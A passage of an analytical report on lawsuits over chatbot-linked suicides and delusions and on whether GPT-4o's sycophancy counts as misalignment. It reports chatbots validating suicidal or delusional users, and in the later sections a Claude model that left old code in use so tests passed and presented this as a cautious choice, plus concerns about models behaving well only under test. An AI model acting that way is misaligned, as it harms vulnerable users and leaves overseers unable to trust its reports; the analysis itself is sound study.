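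Free-speech advocates objected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and says courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong. Their criticism has some force, since people plainly read chatbot replies as ideas and information. But Conway left open whether the output was protected, and the company could have returned to the question with a fuller argument.

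Conway also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough for a duty of care. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that its technology and computing services had been essential to the app and that its own researchers had identified the dangers. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present during the conduct she complained of.

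In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The allegations never went to trial, and no judge or jury found any defendant liable. Conway's order remains influential, but it is a trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts. According to Futurism, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

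### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind against the company. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, the parents claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI did not warn users of the dangers, and they rely on both strict liability and negligence for each claim. They are also suing for wrongful death and under the California law against unfair competition.

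According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. His parents allege that it validated his despair, isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They blame features of GPT-4o that they say encouraged dependency, including its memory, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing to about a week to launch the model before a Google announcement. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

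The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than recklessness. They say that OpenAI's rules once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the company instructed it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations and relaxed the rules again in February 2025. By their account, Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. This growth fits their theory but does not prove it, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often under either set of rules.

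OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It argued that Adam had shown signs of serious risk, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times. It also blamed misuse, saying that Adam had broken its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from getting around its safeguards.

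ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to sources of help, which supports OpenAI's case on causation. The referrals may weaken its case on knowledge and design, because ChatGPT detected the danger 100 times and still continued the conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its misuse defence is weaker, because companies generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI already tested its models on questions about suicide before launch. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular way Adam got past the safeguards.

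### How the deaths relate to the April update

The dates show that the withdrawn GPT-4o update could not have caused the deaths, though news reports can give the impression that it did because they often mention the deaths and the rollback together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies after months of using Character.AI |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies after months of using ChatGPT |
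| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls out the sycophantic update |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI restores the previous version |
| May 2025 | Allan Brooks begins his three weeks of delusional conversations |

Setzer used another company's chatbot and died before GPT-4o was released. Raine used GPT-4o, but he died 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out the update, so his parents' case is about the model as it was before then.

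This limits how the Raines can use the rollback. Plaintiffs sometimes cite a later repair as evidence that the original design was defective, and California courts allow this in strict liability cases. But OpenAI's repair in April restored the previous version of GPT-4o, presumably the one Adam had been using. The company's admission that the update was too sycophantic therefore doesn't cover that version. The admission may still help show that OpenAI had no proper test for sycophancy, which was also true of earlier releases if the April review was typical.

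Brooks's case raises a similar difficulty because his conversations began after the rollback. If GPT-4o harmed both him and Raine, the cause must have been in the model before the update and remained after the rollback.

### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and Brooks is one of the three survivors. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If such warnings exist and predate the launch, they would be stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew than anything in its public accounts of the April update.

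The seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which by then covered twelve lawsuits. Coordination avoids repeated interviews with the same witnesses and conflicting rulings on the same legal questions. Each case still has its own facts, and Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

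The petition behind the order lists the features that the plaintiffs call defects: a memory that stores intimate details, a human manner, "heightened sycophancy", prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. Four of the families also argue that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that the petition is a partisan document. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in the petition that all eight cases involved the same version of the product. All eight people used GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model repeatedly under that name, so a jury may have to consider which version each person used.

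By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it a "software based service". If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims and would have to rely more on negligence. The families respond that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice.

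The newest cases extend beyond GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If they prove this, it will be harder to attribute the deaths to one unusually flattering model.

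In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had wanted the related state cases to go first, but Seeborg found that they would not resolve every claim. He did not decide who was to blame.

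In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also raised a free-speech defence, so another court may have to answer the question that Conway left open.

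### The attorneys general suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. The eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not.

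This case is easier to prove in one respect, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can usually win without showing that the product caused a particular person's death. The state has to show that the company's statements were misleading, and it can compare them with the company's own test results. The states' examples of harm include encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice.

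The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase their use of ChatGPT and make them dependent on it. OpenAI's disclosures support only part of this. The company trained GPT-4o on user approval and considered usage when it evaluated new versions. Neither fact shows that it wanted people to become dependent, and OpenAI has said publicly that it overlooked the risk. To prove a deliberate strategy, the states would need internal documents showing that staff knew flattery was creating dependency and kept it for that reason.

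In response to the suits, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

### What a verdict could settle

If a jury found for the Raines on the design claim, it would be deciding that GPT-4o was unsafe in a way the law does not accept. The finding would apply to the version Adam used, though other plaintiffs would try to build on it. Evidence of what OpenAI knew could matter more to outsiders than the verdict. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. That process could reveal who warned of sycophancy, when, and what executives did about it. A settlement could keep most of this evidence private, as happened in Garcia's case.

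On causation, a jury would decide only whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in Adam's death. It could do so from the transcript and the testimony of people who knew him, without considering how often chatbots harm people. Jurors who believed that Adam would have died anyway would have to find for OpenAI, even if they thought its chatbot was dangerous.

None of these findings requires an explanation of why the model behaved as it did. The Raines' complaint alleges both that ChatGPT kept talking about suicide because OpenAI's written rules required it to and that training had made it inclined to agree with whatever a user felt. Either explanation could amount to a design defect, so a jury would not have to choose between them.

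## Misalignment or product failure: the arguments

The source of ChatGPT's behaviour matters more to people who call the model misaligned than to a jury, because a model that follows a bad instruction is doing what its developer told it to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, make the best-known case for misalignment. Their essay *AI Induced Psychosis* (August 2025) shares its title with the Alignment Forum comparison, but is an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other writers reach similar conclusions by different routes. The four premises below are a reconstruction of the argument, not a quotation from any of them:

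1. GPT-4o's flattery departed from what OpenAI intended.
2. The flattery came from tendencies the model had learned in training, not from an instruction.
3. It harmed users on a large scale.
4. A learned, unintended and harmful tendency is misalignment.

### What OpenAI intended

OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. Both facts suggest that it did not want a sycophantic model. But a company also has aims beyond its published rules. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries asked more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about those aims.

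Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, and one that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the company meant only its formal spot checks.

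Some staff therefore saw the problem before the launch. But accepting the risk of flattery is different from wanting it, and the premise fails only if OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users so that they would use it more.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also says OpenAI tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is weak, since people also return to something that flatters them.

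OpenAI's later conduct shows how much the return rate mattered. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is evidence that OpenAI wanted growth, but not that it wanted flattery, and it dates from six months after the update. The premise holds if "intended" refers to OpenAI's stated rules, but it is weaker if the word covers everything the company was trying to achieve.

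### Training, instructions and design decisions

The model's instructions played some part. Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce the system prompt of 25 April, which told the model to "match the user's vibe", and its replacement, which told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users explained flattery as a by-product of training, while many thought it was a business decision and cited the system prompt as proof. But matching a user's tone does not require praising a bad business plan. OpenAI also had to bring back an earlier model after changing the prompt, which suggests that most of the problem came from what the model had learned.

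According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

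This history helps to explain why the problems continued after the rollback. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks was therefore presumably talking to a model that OpenAI's chief executive considered too sycophantic.

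In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies design them to flatter for profit. The Decoder reports a claim that would support him, from the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin. He wrote that people had reacted badly when ChatGPT's memory feature showed them blunt notes about their personalities, "hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If OpenAI trained the model to flatter on purpose, the first premise of the argument for misalignment is false. But Parakhin was not speaking for OpenAI, and neither of its postmortems mentions such a decision.

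Schneier is right that companies choose what to reward, but he goes too far in saying that the technology contributes nothing. As *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) recounts, Anthropic's researchers found that models trained on human feedback often agree with users instead of correcting them, and that larger models can be more prone to this. Companies can counteract the tendency, but it can arise without their intending it.

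Flattery may not be the main thing that sustains a delusional conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies mattered more. Consistency is usually desirable, and models learn it in training too, so the second premise still holds. But the finding does mean that giving less weight to user ratings might fix only part of the problem.

### Models that "know better"

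The evidence only partly supports the premise about harm. Chatbots did reinforce delusions, and flattery changed people's attitudes in experiments, but nobody has measured how many people became ill because of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but a newspaper's search can't show how common such cases are.

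About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point, so a critic could say that the people in the news stories would have broken down anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument holds either way, and they compare the chatbot to a man called John. John agrees that it is wrong to inflame psychosis, even in people who are prone to it, and that telling such people they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. He then tells his friends who are close to psychosis exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that John is behaving badly whether or not his friends were already vulnerable, and that nobody should give him a great deal of power, however helpful he is to everyone else.

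In their view, ChatGPT is like John. It readily says that it should not drive people towards psychosis and can describe how to avoid doing so. Yet when a conversation drifts towards grandiosity and impossible technology, it calls the user brilliant and escalates. They also stress that AI companies failed to stop this during months of bad publicity. They conclude that training gives a model "brittle proxies" rather than the goals its developers intend. These proxies resemble the intended goals in familiar situations but differ from them elsewhere.

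The analogy assumes that John has the same thoughts in both situations. But a model that can describe the danger when asked a general question about psychosis may not recognise it a hundred messages into a chat about a new kind of mathematics. The essay's own example, Gemini's opposite verdicts on Brooks's discovery, is ambiguous. When Gemini continued the old conversation, it may have recognised the problem and carried on, or the earlier messages may have stopped it from noticing.

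*Lost in Delusion* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It covers 4,200 conversations with six models, in matched versions where the user was either distressed and delusional or only distressed. The models detected distress equally well in both versions but differed in whether they acted on it, which the paper calls a "recognition-intervention gap". When the researchers had the models assess the user for delusion and gave them explicit guidance, the models confirmed fewer delusions and enabled less harm. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the models could do better and by default did not. The support is limited because recognising that a user is distressed is easier than recognising that one's own reply is feeding a false belief.

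A model's knowledge is easier to establish when a question has one right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the correct answer to a neutral version of the question. If it answers that 18 − 12 is 6 but accepts a user's claim that it is 5, ignorance doesn't explain the agreement. No comparable test exists for a conversation about a user's belief that they have a cosmic mission.

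None of this establishes the essay's claim that the model doesn't care. A person who smokes despite knowing the harm may still care a good deal about their health. The gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour is real, but a habit that training had strengthened in one setting and not corrected in another would also produce such a gap.

### What a successful fix would show

The claim that companies tried for months to fix the problem and failed is the weaker half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. OpenAI did change its prompt, its training and its tests. But it also kept the flattering March version as the default until August and brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who missed it. Because OpenAI held back to protect a popular product, its record does not show that it was unable to fix the problem.

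Later models are better, but unevenly. One reviewer in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a sentence that seemed to validate them. Another saw it redirect a user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% for spirituality, a common theme of chatbot delusions.

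Yudkowsky and Soares saw a "decent chance" that companies would get AI-induced psychosis under control. But they think such a fix would only hide a symptom, and they predict that models will keep showing other strange behaviour until they are clever enough to fake what engineers want to see.

This makes their position hard to test. They can take persistent flattery as a sign that companies cannot control their models, and its disappearance as a sign that companies have only hidden it. An employee of an AI company made a similar complaint in an April 2026 discussion of alignment, writing that people treat sycophancy and AI psychosis as bad news about alignment but do not treat the absence of other predicted failures as good news.

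A better test is whether a fix carries over to situations developers did not train for. Suppose a company teaches a model to give honest opinions of essays and business plans. If the model also stops encouraging people who believe they are prophets, the training has changed something general. If each subject needs its own correction, the patch theory looks more plausible. Anthropic's figures slightly favour the patch theory, but some of the difference between subjects may arise because claims about spirituality are harder to check and to contradict politely.

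### The case for product failure

The rival account explains the episode without attributing goals or knowledge to the model. OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, saw usage rise and released the resulting model despite doubts among its own staff. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had found in 2020 tests that its technology sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance in response to questions about suicide and eating disorders. She told the *New York Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI used one in a launch decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that ten days before the update, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release.

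OpenAI was also able to make the model less flattering once it decided to. Some commentators therefore place the conflict outside the model, between the company's safety aims and its product aims. They see another conflict within users, who say they want honesty and then reward flattery. Better technical control would resolve neither conflict, because a company with perfect control over its model could still choose the version that kept more people coming back.

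The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, compares flattery to interfaces that trick people into acting against their own wishes, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, and to video feeds that adapt to keep each person watching. A flattered user who publishes a "groundbreaking" idea and meets indifference may go back to the chatbot for comfort and become more dependent on it. When readers objected that OpenAI had not intended the flattery, Goedecke replied that a broken unsubscribe button traps customers whether or not anyone broke it on purpose. He also thinks the flattery was largely deliberate, meant to win benchmarks and retain users.

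The comparison with algorithmic feeds does not clearly favour the product view, since Altman once called them the first misaligned AIs to operate at scale. A sycophantic model also differs from most defective products. An engineer can find a missing safety guard on a machine by looking at the drawings, but nothing in OpenAI's plans showed that GPT-4o would flatter people, and staff discovered that it did by talking to it. Commercial pressure explains why the company released the model, but not why it had so little idea beforehand of what its training would produce.

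A middle position holds that the training worked, because users' feedback did teach the model to please them, but that approval is a poor stand-in for what is good for people. The difference between the two grew as models became better at winning approval. On this view, a chatbot that encourages delusions is still much closer to human values than the AI that turns the world into paperclips in the well-known thought experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept most of this mechanism, since they use "proxy" to mean an imperfect stand-in for a goal. They disagree with the middle position about how far a more capable model might drift from what people value, and the GPT-4o episode can't settle that.

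### Aligned with what

The remaining premise is a definition, and not everyone accepts it. Fortune (2025) quotes a Stanford paper that calls sycophancy a "form of misalignment", in which models give up truth for agreement. Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition, intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His definition does not specify which person, and it depends on what the AI is trying to do, which is difficult to establish for a chatbot.

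Whether a chatbot's behavior counts as misalignment depends heavily on the standard used, as three cases show. The first is the April update. The second is a companion that xAI released in 2025 with instructions to act like an extremely jealous romantic partner. The third is a hypothetical chatbot that plays a villain in a fantasy story and stays in character, as its developer designed it to.

| Standard | April update to GPT-4o | Jealous companion | Role-play villain |
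|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's stated rules | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Developer's commercial aims | Aligned in tests, misaligned after the backlash | Aligned while it attracts users | Aligned while it attracts users |
| User's immediate wishes | Aligned for many users | Aligned for those who want it | Aligned |
| User's lasting interests | Misaligned for some users | Probably misaligned for a lonely user | Depends on the user |

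Users' immediate wishes are an especially poor guide to whether a model is aligned. Platformer reported that OpenAI faced the largest user backlash in its history when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Judged by those wishes, GPT-5 would be the misaligned model, even though it was less flattering. Users' lasting interests are closer to what most people care about, but they are hard to measure, and a company that acted on its own view of them could easily become overbearing.

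The jealous companion poses a problem for the view that misalignment is the same as harm. It may harm a lonely person more than GPT-4o did, but it follows its instructions and its jealousy is intended, so it is not misaligned under the fourth premise. If harm to users were enough, cigarettes and slot machines would be misaligned too, and the word would no longer identify a problem with AI. The villain example shows that context also matters, since the same performance could be harmless fun for an adult and dangerous for a child who has stopped treating it as fiction.

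The April update was misaligned with both OpenAI's stated rules and the interests of the users it harmed. It was also a product failure, because OpenAI chose the reward, had no test for the problem and released the update despite internal doubts. Both descriptions can apply because misalignment concerns how the model's behaviour compares with a standard, while product failure concerns who was responsible for releasing it.

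### More capable systems

People who worry about advanced AI often have strategic deception in mind, which is worse than flattery and requires a model to pursue an aim of its own and hide it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a fortune and must hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants are saints, some are sycophants who seek the child's approval, and some are schemers who behave well at the interview to steal the money later. There is no evidence that GPT-4o pursued a hidden aim of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that chatbots do not seem to be strategic about causing psychosis. They point out that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

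Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sees a problem more closely related to sycophancy in models that do long technical tasks. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they had not. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed, and its summary presented this as a cautious choice. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

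Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, where work that only looks good earns the same reward as good work. Thumbs-up ratings can likewise reward answers that only look good. He does not think the models have coherent goals of their own or are sabotaging anything, but he believes the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. His evidence comes mainly from his own unusually difficult projects, and he gave a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year.

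Although he thinks current models are misaligned, he is more cautious about AI psychosis. Someone who wrongly believes that a model has helped them achieve a breakthrough may be a victim of the same tendency, especially with recent models. But he guesses that many cases, particularly those involving GPT-4o, come from models going along with the user's mood in something like role play, which he considers mostly unrelated.

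Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* he describes automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple measures worked well, and misbehaviour by AI agents fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests after it added some training data aimed at the problem. But Leike says this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He considers the problem unsolved for models whose work humans can no longer follow.

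Greenblatt and Leike disagree partly about whether to trust the measurements. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse in use than he expected from Anthropic's reports, and he suspects that the company has fitted its models to its own tests. GPT-4o, whose scores looked good before launch, partly supports that suspicion.

The episode also shows that detecting a fault depends heavily on who can see it. Users exposed the flattery within days because it was crude and easy to share. ChatGPT told one person who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Harm in private conversations took much longer to surface. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations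 and child exploitation, but not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. The company did not publish estimates of how many users showed such signs until October.

Someone who enjoys being flattered, or who believes that a piece of work is finished, has no reason to complain, so this kind of misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months without any deception by the model. A model that deliberately concealed its faults would be even harder to catch, because it would behave well whenever it recognised a test. OpenAI now searches conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, but harm that nobody has thought to search for would again be discovered only when users or their families reported it.
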